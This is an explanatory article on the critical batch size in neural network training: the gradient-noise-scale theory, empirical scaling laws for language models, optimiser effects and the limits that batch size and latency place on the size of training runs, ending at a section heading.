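# Critical batch size: the limit on data-parallel training and its role in arguments about AI scaling

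## What is the critical batch size, and how does gradient noise predict it?

The critical batch size is roughly the largest number of training examples that a neural network can usefully process per parameter update. Below it, doubling both the batch size and the number of chips cuts training time about in half, for about the same total computation. Above it, adding chips raises the cost but saves little time. Engineers care about the number because they must choose a batch size before an expensive run. It also comes up in arguments about how large training runs can become and how fast AI could improve, because it limits how much a company can shorten training by buying more chips.

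*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gave the standard explanation of the limit, which attributes it to noise. A small sample of examples gives only a rough estimate of the best direction in which to move the parameters. Past a certain sample size, the estimate is so good that more examples barely improve it.

### Steps, batches and chips

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function scores the output, with lower scores for better answers. For a language model, the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the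 gradient.

Each such move is a gradient step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so the training program draws a sample of examples, called the batch, and averages their gradients. The batch size is the number of examples in the sample, or of tokens for a language model. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the averaged gradient unchanged, while Adam, the usual method for language models, rescales it separately for each parameter.

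Training steps have to happen one after another, because each starts from the parameters the last one produced, but the examples within a batch can be processed at the same time. In data parallelism, many chips each hold a copy of the model and compute gradients for their own share of the batch, then combine the results to update the parameters. The batch size therefore caps the number of chips this method can keep busy. Developers can also split the model itself across chips, a separate technique with its own limits. Batches for large language models run to millions of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 went from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, and the Chinese model MiniMax-01 went from 16 million to 128 million, according to *LIBRA* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch size during a run.

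Developers count the computation in a training run in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as an addition or multiplication. Training a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and the same compute budget.

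Under this Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times larger and ten times as much data. Developers often train on more data than the rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). For a given number of tokens, the batch size determines the number of training steps. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens take 1.4 million steps in batches of a million tokens, or 140,000 steps in batches of ten million. The larger batches reach the same performance in a tenth as many steps only if the model learns as much from each token, which it does not beyond the critical batch size.

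### Where the noise scale comes from

The average gradient of a very small batch depends more on which examples happen to be in it than on the true slope of the loss, so doubling the batch size gives a clearly better direction. Two very large batches already give almost identical gradients, so doubling their size barely improves the direction. McCandlish and colleagues made this precise by asking how much a single step can lower the loss with a batch of B examples.

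Suppose G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients, which measures how widely they scatter around G. The mean of B independently drawn gradients has expected value G and covariance Σ/B, so averaging ten times as many examples cuts the variance to a tenth.

Next, approximate the loss L near the current parameters θ by a quadratic. If the parameters move a distance set by ε against some direction V, then

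L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. In training, V is the noisy batch gradient. Substituting it, and averaging over all the batches that chance could have drawn, gives the expected loss after the step:

L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

The middle term is the gain from going downhill, and the batch size has no effect on it. The last term is the cost of moving too far on a curved surface. Noise adds to that cost through tr(HΣ), the trace of HΣ (the sum of its diagonal entries), and a larger batch shrinks this part in proportion to 1/B. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step size:

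ε_best = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

In this expression ε_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) is the best step for a noiseless gradient, and

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

is the gradient noise scale. With the best step put back into the expected loss, the improvement per step comes out as

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from a noiseless step. A batch one-tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of that maximum. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%, and one ten times larger achieves 91%. The curve bends smoothly, with no cliff anywhere, so a "critical" size is a convention about where on the bend to put the mark.

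Computing H is too expensive for routine use. McCandlish and colleagues therefore also considered the case in which H is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the loss curves equally in every direction. H then cancels, which leaves the simple noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. They called the assumption "unrealistic" but reported that the two versions typically differed only by a small constant factor in practice.

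The simple version also takes almost no extra computation to measure. The squared length of a batch gradient averages |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so noise makes small-batch gradients longer. In data-parallel training, each chip already computes the gradient of its own small share of the batch, and the chips combine these into the full-batch gradient. The squared lengths at the two batch sizes give two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ).

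### Trading steps against data

A training run has many steps, and the noise scale changes along the way. To match the progress of one noiseless step, a run with batch size B needs 1 + B_noise/B steps, which use up B + B_noise examples. Adding these up over a whole run at a fixed batch size gives the total steps S and total examples E:

S = S_min + E_min/B

E = E_min + B × S_min

S_min is the number of steps that a run with unlimited batches would need to reach a chosen loss. E_min is the number of examples that a run with very small batches would need to reach the same loss. Eliminating B leaves a hyperbola:

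(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min, where E_min is the minimum number of examples and S_min is the minimum number of steps. Their theory predicts that B_crit equals the noise scale averaged over the run. A run at that batch size takes twice both minimums.

Suppose a language model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens to reach some target. B_crit is then 1 million tokens.

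| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

The model is the same size in each row, so compute is proportional to the number of tokens processed. Going from 100,000 to 1 million tokens per batch cuts the number of steps by 82% and increases compute by 82%. Going from 1 million to 10 million cuts steps by only 45% and multiplies compute by 5.5. The run needs at least 10,000 steps at any batch size.

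Training at B_crit takes twice the minimum data and compute. Developers who want less overhead will use smaller batches, and some researchers define the critical batch size lower for that reason. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open collection of noise-scale measurements, uses a convention that allows only 20% overhead. On the hyperbola above, 20% more data corresponds to a batch one-fifth the size of B_crit, so published critical batch sizes can differ about fivefold just because they use different definitions.

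### What the 2018 experiments found

McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction on eight tasks in image classification, image generation, language modelling and game playing. For each task, they trained models at a wide range of batch sizes, retuning the learning rate at each size. They recorded how many steps and examples the best runs needed to reach a series of targets, then fitted the hyperbola to these results to find the critical batch size. They compared this with the simple noise scale from a single well-tuned run. The averages over training were as follows.

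| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 | 900 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 500 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder on SVHN images | 40 | 2 |
| Variational autoencoder on SVHN images | 200 | 10 |
| Billion Word language model (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
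| Atari games (frames) | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one (frames) | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five (frames) | over 8 million (estimate) | 24 million |

The hyperbola fitted most of the tasks well. McCandlish and colleagues reported critical batch sizes from 20, for the autoencoder, to over 10 million, for the five-a-side version of the computer game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound, because the full set of runs would have taken too much compute and they instead used the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using.

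Agreement to within about a factor of ten is informative over a range that wide. Researchers had for years trained Atari and ImageNet models with much smaller batches than they needed, and they would have learned this from one measurement that takes little compute. But the measurement isn't precise enough for a developer to choose between batches of 1 million and 4 million tokens.

Some of the misses are large. The critical size for MNIST was less than a quarter of the noise scale, and for the SVHN classifier it was an eighth. For both generative image models the error ran the other way, with critical sizes twenty times the noise scale, and McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for the pattern. Part of it probably lies in the assumption of equal curvature, since on SVHN the full noise scale predicted the critical size better than the simple one did. For ImageNet the trouble was with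 the measured value. Other researchers had trained with batches of 64,000 images without losing efficiency, against the 15,000 found here, and McCandlish and colleagues noted that they had not used the latest techniques, such as a separate learning rate for each layer. (Doubts about the noise scale as a predictor for language models came later, notably from Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*.)

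The noise scale typically grew tenfold or more during training. As the loss falls, the average gradient shrinks while the scatter around it stays about the same, so their ratio rises. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a plain-language account of the work, suggests that an image classifier might first learn edges and textures, which a few pictures are enough to show. It might only later learn cats and dogs, when it can use many more pictures at once before they become redundant. A fixed batch size is therefore too large early in training and too small later. In theory, the best schedule keeps the batch size proportional to the square root of the noise scale, though the predicted saving for SVHN was only about 4%.

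To test whether model size itself raises the critical batch size, McCandlish and colleagues trained recurrent language models, a type that preceded today's transformers, in three sizes. At equal loss, the noise scale was about the same in all three. The bigger models finished with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss. Aach and colleagues found the same in transformers with 22 million to 1 billion parameters.

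### Where the theory could fail

The derivation covers only a single step, and the step that lowers the loss most may be a poor choice for the run as a whole. McCandlish and colleagues noted this caveat and found signs of it. In two quite different models, the average update settled at about twice the length that would have lowered the loss most. Under the quadratic approximation, a step that long would not lower the loss at all, yet both models kept learning. This is probably because the curvature is uneven (poor conditioning), so the parameters swing back and forth across the steep directions while moving slowly along the shallow ones. The theory is therefore a doubtful description of individual steps, and the case for the hyperbola rests mainly on how well it fits whole runs.

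A noise scale measured with a badly tuned learning rate is unreliable. When McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose sixteenfold, then fell back once they restored the setting. Bad tuning can also make large batches look worse than they are, which makes a later OpenAI result hard to interpret. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that a batch eight times larger reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times faster early in training. The team had hoped for an eightfold speed-up, but they had not tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Even so, the result does not necessarily contradict the theory. Between the two batch sizes, 123,000 and 983,000 observations, the hyperbola gives a 2.5-fold saving in steps if the critical size is about 270,000, which is plausible so early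 in a run.

The theory also covers only training loss, and several researchers had reported that models trained with large batches do worse on new data. At the same time as the OpenAI work, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google tested this in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They trained more than 168,000 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of model, dataset and training algorithm, and tuned the settings separately at every batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches harm performance on new data.

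They attributed much of the earlier disagreement to how people had compared batch sizes. Some had tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a rule of thumb for the rest, which favours sizes near the tuned one. Others had fixed the number of passes through the data, which gives large batches fewer training steps. Large batches sometimes needed extra measures against overfitting. On ImageNet, batches above 16,384 images reached the target within the training budget only with label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct answer.

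Shallue and colleagues found the same general pattern in every workload. As batch size grew, the number of training steps needed fell proportionally at first, then more slowly, then not at all. Depending on the workload, the proportional stretch ended at a batch size between 16 and 8,192 examples, and the largest useful batch was between about 512 and 65,536. Some of this variation does not fit the 2018 theory well. Narrower transformers could use larger batches than wider ones even when both had the same target error, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that model size affects the critical batch size only through loss.

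The training algorithm mattered too. For one small image model, the proportional stretch ended at 16 examples with plain SGD and at 256 with momentum (a running average of past gradients) added. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* that Adam extended the stretch further than momentum alone, and that K-FAC, another training algorithm, extended it further still. Both methods compensate for uneven curvature. The simple noise scale assumes that curvature is even, and its formula has no term for the choice of algorithm.

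## How does the critical batch size grow as language models are scaled up?

The 2018 theory gives a first estimate. If the loss is quadratic and curves equally in every direction, the squared length of the gradient is proportional to the reducible loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its floor. The noise scale is the scatter of single-example gradients, which is roughly constant, divided by that squared length. The critical batch size should therefore vary inversely with the reducible loss.

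The Chinchilla experiments show how fast the reducible loss falls. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a refit of their results by Besiroglu and colleagues:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow as the square root of compute, so the two reducible terms shrink roughly as compute^(−0.18). The critical batch size should therefore grow as about compute^(1/6), so a thousand times more compute would allow batches only about three times larger.

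This estimate does not specify which loss floor to use. If the floor is the lowest loss that any model could reach, a larger model should have a larger critical batch size because it gets closer to that floor. If the floor is the lowest loss that a model of the given size could reach, the term in N drops out, and the critical batch size depends only on data, as D^0.37. The two versions give almost the same growth at the Chinchilla ratio, because model size and data grow together. An experiment can distinguish them only by varying either model size or data while holding the other fixed.

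### Data matters, model size hardly does

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text with Adam, using batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens. For each model size, they set a target loss from a run with batches of 256 sequences, then counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach it. Under perfect linear scaling, a batch four times larger needs a quarter as many steps. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps, and therefore at most 20% more data, than linear scaling predicts.

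Developers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule timed to the end of the run, which is awkward when the run has to continue until it reaches a target. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, which did about as well as the usual schedules.

When model size and training data grew together at the Chinchilla ratio, the critical batch size rose from about 380,000 tokens (85 million parameters, 1.7 billion training tokens) to 1.3 million (1.2 billion parameters, 25 billion training tokens). With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the fitted exponent for model size was only 0.087, so a model eight times larger could use batches only 20% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters and the data varied from about a quarter to four times the Chinchilla amount, the critical batch size grew as the number of training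 tokens to the power 0.47. Longer contexts made little difference, and it did not matter whether a model grew by adding layers or by widening them.

When trained on the same amount of data, larger models reached lower losses but had nearly the same critical batch size. This counts against any law in which the critical size depends on loss alone, and fits the version of the theory with a separate floor for each model size, though the measured growth is faster than D^0.37. Zhang and colleagues gave another reason to expect model size to have little effect. With suitable initial settings, very wide networks of different widths train almost identically, so beyond some width extra parameters cannot change the critical size.

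They give their formula as 22.91 × D^0.47, with D in billions of tokens. But it matches their own forecast of 2,833 sequences for a run of 30 billion tokens only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch is in 512-token sequences. With both quantities in tokens, the coefficient is 17.75. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses 22.91 with tokens, which makes the batches 29% too large and cancels the 20% safety margin it then subtracts.

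### Do later measurements agree?

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 models for *Power Lines* (2025), with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and mostly 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. They used the 2018 definition, under which a run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum data. For each batch size, they trained runs of several lengths, fitted a curve of loss against tokens, and used it to estimate how many tokens were needed to reach a target loss. The critical batch size grew as D^0.462, where D is the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. When they plotted it against loss or compute instead, different model sizes fell on separate lines.

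The close match between the exponents 0.47 and 0.462 is partly luck. The 20% definition includes a constant contribution from the 256-sequence reference batch, which lowers the measured exponent. Zhang and colleagues' fitted curves also give the 2018 quantity, E_min/S_min, which grew as about D^0.6 between their smallest and largest runs. Bergsma and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.5 when they included their largest runs in the fit.

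The absolute sizes are a better test. Under the 2018 definition, the fits by Zhang and colleagues give critical sizes of 1.1 million tokens for a run of 1.7 billion tokens and 5.7 million for a run of 25 billion. The law from *Power Lines* gives 1.8 million and 6.1 million. The two agree well, given that the groups used different data, context lengths and learning-rate schedules. There is good evidence that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of data up to a few hundred billion tokens, but the exponent is not reliable to two decimal places.

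Bergsma and colleagues predicted a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for the language model BERT, which was trained on about 85 billion tokens. This is consistent with an earlier finding by the developers of LAMB, a training algorithm designed for large batches, that doubling the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens made BERT's training no faster. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that, in models that learn to fill in hidden tokens, the critical batch size did not depend on model size and grew more slowly than the amount of training data.

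If the amount of training data sets the critical batch size, a developer who wants to finish training quickly should train a smaller model on more tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found that with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, in both time and compute. This assumes that time per step is proportional to model size. If developers could split a larger model across chips so that each step took no longer, large models trained on little data would finish sooner, though they would use more compute.

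### The critical size is not the optimal size

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given model and number of tokens. In the 2018 theory it is a single example, because smaller batches always use data more efficiently. In real training with Adam, however, very small batches can give a higher loss than moderate ones. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, the loss was 2.579 with batches of 129,000 tokens, 2.563 with 516,000, and 2.637 with 4.1 million. They did not know why very small batches did worse, but suggested that Adam's other settings might need retuning.

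In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a law in which batch size grows as compute^0.33. People often read it as a law for the critical batch size, but Bergsma and colleagues treat it as one for the optimal size, as does *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). For modern model sizes, DeepSeek's recommended batches mostly fall between the optimal and critical sizes reported in *Power Lines*, so the law is weak evidence about how the critical size grows.

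Schaipp proposed a single formula that covers both quantities. It splits the data term of the Chinchilla formula into one term for the batch size in tokens, M, and one for the number of steps, K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

The total data D equals M × K, so for fixed D a larger batch lowers the batch term and raises the step term. The batch size that minimizes the loss grows as D^(γ/(β+γ)). Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 results from a public collection of training runs and obtained D^0.566. The formula also reproduces the finding that the critical batch size depends on data and hardly on model size. This is only mild support for the formula, which assumes that model size has no effect on the batch and step terms. The fit also put the irreducible loss E at about zero, which cannot be right for language, because the next word is never fully predictable.

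Scaling laws for the optimal batch size disagree more than those for the critical batch size. The table compares them for a thousandfold increase in compute at the Chinchilla ratio.

| Law | Quantity | Growth with compute | Batch growth for 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of reducible loss | Critical (theory) | C^(1/6) | 3× |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical (20% extra data) | C^0.235 | 5× |
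| Bergsma and colleagues | Critical (100% extra data) | C^0.231 | 5× |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal | C^0.19 | 4× |
| Schaipp | Optimal | C^0.28 | 7× |
| DeepSeek | Probably optimal | C^0.33 | 10× |

The optimal batch size is hard to estimate precisely because the loss barely changes around it. Schaipp estimates that the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute span a roughly fourfold range. Leaving out the longest runs changed a direct fit of the exponent from 0.584 to 0.468. Data grows 32-fold in the same comparison, so the number of steps must also rise under every one of these laws.

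### How the critical size changes during a run

The laws above give one critical batch size for a whole training run. Merrill and colleagues instead measured it at particular points during training, using OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They continued training from a saved copy of a partly trained model several times, each time with a different batch size, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They compared losses after 2 billion more tokens and defined the critical size as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches.

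Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly during training, then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The gradient noise scale, measured on the same models, underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues pointed to its assumptions of plain SGD and even curvature, which are doubtful for language models. A developer who relied on the noise scale here would have chosen batches far smaller than necessary.

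Late in training, however, the test behind the plateau can detect a batch that disrupts the model but not one that merely wastes tokens. On the Chinchilla fit above, a model that has already seen 500 billion tokens improves by less than 0.001 over the next 2 billion, well inside the test's tolerance of 0.01. The plateau is also hard to reconcile with the power laws at large scale. If the critical size stops rising during a run, its average over longer and longer runs must eventually stop rising too. Merrill and colleagues left open whether their pattern could produce square-root growth.

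Their full training run is stronger evidence. Because the critical batch size starts low and rises, they began with a small batch and doubled it whenever the measured critical size passed twice the current batch, a method called batch-size warmup. The batch doubled twice, from about 4 million to 17 million tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than the original OLMo run with 43% fewer steps. The original run used the smaller batch throughout, so the saving mainly shows that its batch was too small for most of training. It doesn't show how much better a gradual increase is than a well-chosen fixed batch.

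### Better optimisers may raise the limit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) used a noisy quadratic model to explain why the optimiser, or training algorithm, should affect the critical batch size. The model's loss is shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with random noise added to the gradient. Noise limits the safe step size when batches are small, but the steepest direction limits it when they are large. Progress along the shallow directions is then slow however accurate the gradient is. Preconditioning rescales the gradient to even out the curvature, which permits larger steps in the shallow directions and makes a more accurate gradient useful up to a larger batch size.

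Adam does this one parameter at a time, whereas newer optimisers work on whole weight matrices. Muon adjusts each matrix update to have about equal strength in all its principal directions. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam there, and rotates back.

Essential AI tested Muon in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), using batches of up to 16 million tokens and models of up to 4 billion parameters. AdamW, the standard version of Adam, needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, and the ratio between them did not shrink as batches grew. This makes Muon attractive for large-batch training, but it is only partial evidence that Muon has a larger critical batch size. If AdamW needed 30% more tokens at every batch size, both optimisers would start losing efficiency at the same batch size. Muon's critical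 batch size is larger only where the ratio rises with batch size. Essential AI saw this rise clearly for easier loss targets and less clearly for harder ones.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that the optimizers Muon and SOAP trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW degraded. A 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 50-million-token batches ended with a lower loss than the same model trained with AdamW on 25-million-token batches. SOAP had to be modified first, because the standard version updates its coordinates only every few steps, which made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge with large batches.

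The size of the advantage is uncertain for several reasons. Khona and colleagues set learning rates by a square-root rule instead of tuning them at each batch size, a shortcut that Shallue and colleagues had blamed for earlier disagreements. They also used batch-size warmup in the large-batch pretraining runs but not at the baseline size. Benchmark scores were mixed too. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored 58.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with batches of 25 million tokens, but 55.6 with batches of 75 million. Training with AdamW gave only 54.5 at 25 million.

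Smaller experiments give mixed evidence on whether matrix-based optimisers raise the critical batch size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which studies training with weights confined to a sphere, loss rose by at most 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. Over about the same range, loss rose by 0.027 in the AdamW runs in *Power Lines*, which used 12 billion tokens. But *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's lead over AdamW narrowed at the largest batches for a 320-million-parameter model. Muon's critical batch size was also higher when its momentum was lower. Matrix-based optimisers probably have a moderately higher limit, but these results do not establish that it grows faster with data.

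### Large models, sparse models and reinforcement learning

Developers already use batches large enough for these laws to matter. Llama 3 was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens with 16 million tokens per batch, below the 28 million that the 20% law gives for a run of that length. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano used 25 million tokens per batch for a run on the order of 3 trillion tokens, for which the 20% law gives 13 million and the *Power Lines* law gives 56 million. The 20% law was fitted to runs of at most about 25 billion tokens, so applying it to Llama 3 means extrapolating 600-fold.

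Nemotron 3 Nano is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert sees on average one thirty-second of the batch. As Khona and colleagues pointed out, a batch of 100 million tokens then gives each expert only about 3 million. Experts often hold more than 90% of the parameters, so most of the parameters train at a modest batch size. The shared layers still process every token, and they probably set the limit. The NVIDIA runs show that sparse models can train with very large batches, but they cover only two or three batch sizes per model, which is too few to locate the critical size.

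Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, may have a larger critical batch size than the pretraining runs behind these laws. A single score for a long attempt gives little information about which tokens helped, so the gradient is noisier and the theory predicts a larger critical size. The 2018 Dota 2 results fit this prediction, with critical sizes in the millions of frames. The pretraining coefficients are therefore a poor guide to how far reinforcement learning for language models can be spread across chips.

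## How large a training run does the limit allow?

Training data grows faster than the critical batch size, so larger runs need more gradient steps. Each step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. A run with a deadline therefore has a maximum size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated this maximum for language models trained for three months on NVIDIA H100 chips. They found that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP are impossible.

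### How chips share a training run

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large matrices of parameters. The layers and the gradient steps both have to run in order, because each one needs the result of the one before. Developers can split the batch across chips, and they can also split the width of each layer by dividing its matrices across chips.

Chips can divide the work of training in four ways. In data parallelism, each chip processes part of the batch, and the chips combine their gradients once per step. In tensor parallelism, chips hold different pieces of the same matrix and must combine partial results after every one or two multiplications. In pipeline parallelism, chips hold different layers, and each passes its output to the chip that holds the next layers. In expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, chips hold different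 experts, and each token's intermediate results go to the chip that holds the expert chosen for that token.

Large runs combine these methods because each method's communication overhead grows with the number of ways it splits the work, while the total number of chips is the product of those numbers. Falcon-180B, an open language model, was trained on 4,096 chips, with the work split 64 ways by data, 8 by pipeline and 8 by tensor.

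The critical batch size limits pipeline parallelism as well as data parallelism. If the whole batch moved through the pipeline as one block, only one group of chips would be working at any time, so developers split the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. In a simple schedule with 8 stages, the chips sit idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 11% of the time with 56. Newer schedules remove the idle time but still need about twice as many microbatches as stages, and a small batch can only be split into a few.

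### The latency wall

Latency is the delay before a chip's result is ready for the next operation, however little data is involved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplified each layer to two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which computes gradients. If every multiplication takes at least τ seconds, including communication, a model with L layers needs at least 4Lτ seconds per step.

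Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, which takes 20N/B steps with batches of B tokens. All the steps have to fit into the training time t:

(20N/B) × 4Lτ ≤ t

N ≤ tB / (80Lτ)

*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the work from Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil worked, assumes a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. About half of that latency is the shortest time in which an A100, the chip before the H100, finished a tiny matrix multiplication, and the rest is network delay. A step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months. The largest possible model has about 360 trillion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training it takes 120N², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

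The same substitution gives the ceiling for any values:

C_max = (3/160) × (B/L × t/τ)²

Doubling the batch size quadruples the ceiling, because it allows twice as many parameters and twice as many tokens. Halving the latency or the number of layers has the same effect.

Strictly, the limit is on training tokens, about 7 quadrillion with these values. Developers who train smaller models on more data therefore reach it with less compute, and at 200 tokens per parameter the compute ceiling is ten times lower. They could raise the ceiling by training a huge model on too little data, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because it gets less capability from each FLOP.

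None of this affects current training much, because a single matrix multiplication in a large run takes about 1 to 10 milliseconds, and a few microseconds of delay adds little to that.

### Efficiency falls before the wall

Chips start to spend more of their time waiting for data in training runs well below the wall. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. Large matrices keep it busy, because the arithmetic grows as the cube of a matrix's side and the data only as the square. At 8-bit precision, the chip has to wait for memory when the matrices are smaller than about 900 by 900. Spreading a run over more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, and the links between chips become a bottleneck for much the same reason.

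Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a given run among a given number of chips. They counted training as efficient until utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Dense models could be trained efficiently up to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on V100 chips (released in 2017), 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The H100 did slightly worse than its predecessor because its arithmetic had sped up more than its memory and links. For mixture-of-experts models on H100s, the limit was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

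A developer can get past this limit by buying more chips, since each one adds memory and links. Utilisation is then typically inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips run at half the utilisation and do four times as much computation per day. At the latency wall, utilisation is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so adding chips does not increase the computation done per day.

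Between the two limits, the obstacle is cost. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, even at good utilisation.

### Why assume three months?

The ceiling grows with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could be nine times larger than a three-month run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that very long runs are a mistake because a competitor who starts later gets better chips and algorithms.

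Suppose a company has a fixed budget and deadline, and the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse chips. The total computation is proportional to T × e^(−gT), where T is the length of the run, and it peaks at T = 1/g. With chip progress alone (g = 0.28), the best length is 3.6 years. Algorithmic progress shortens it to 1.2 years, and growing budgets shorten it to 6.5 months. If the company can add new chips during the run, the best length with all three trends is about 10 months. In a later update, Epoch AI put the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and found that the training time of leading models was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, which would bring it to that length around 2027.

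The theory describes developers' decisions poorly. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, an analysis from a 2023 mentorship programme, collected data on 95 training runs. The runs used chips that were on average 2.5 years old, and the researchers who answered questions said they did not generally time their runs around future hardware. Companies also keep their chips after a run, so buying many for a short run wastes less than the theory implies. However, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which ruled out only the tightest of the theory's upper bounds on run length, 5.4 months at the time.

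Three months is therefore a reasonable figure for a typical large run, though a run could perhaps last three times as long. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model for 72 days, and estimates from outside OpenAI put GPT-4's training at around 100 days.

### Faster batch growth moves both limits

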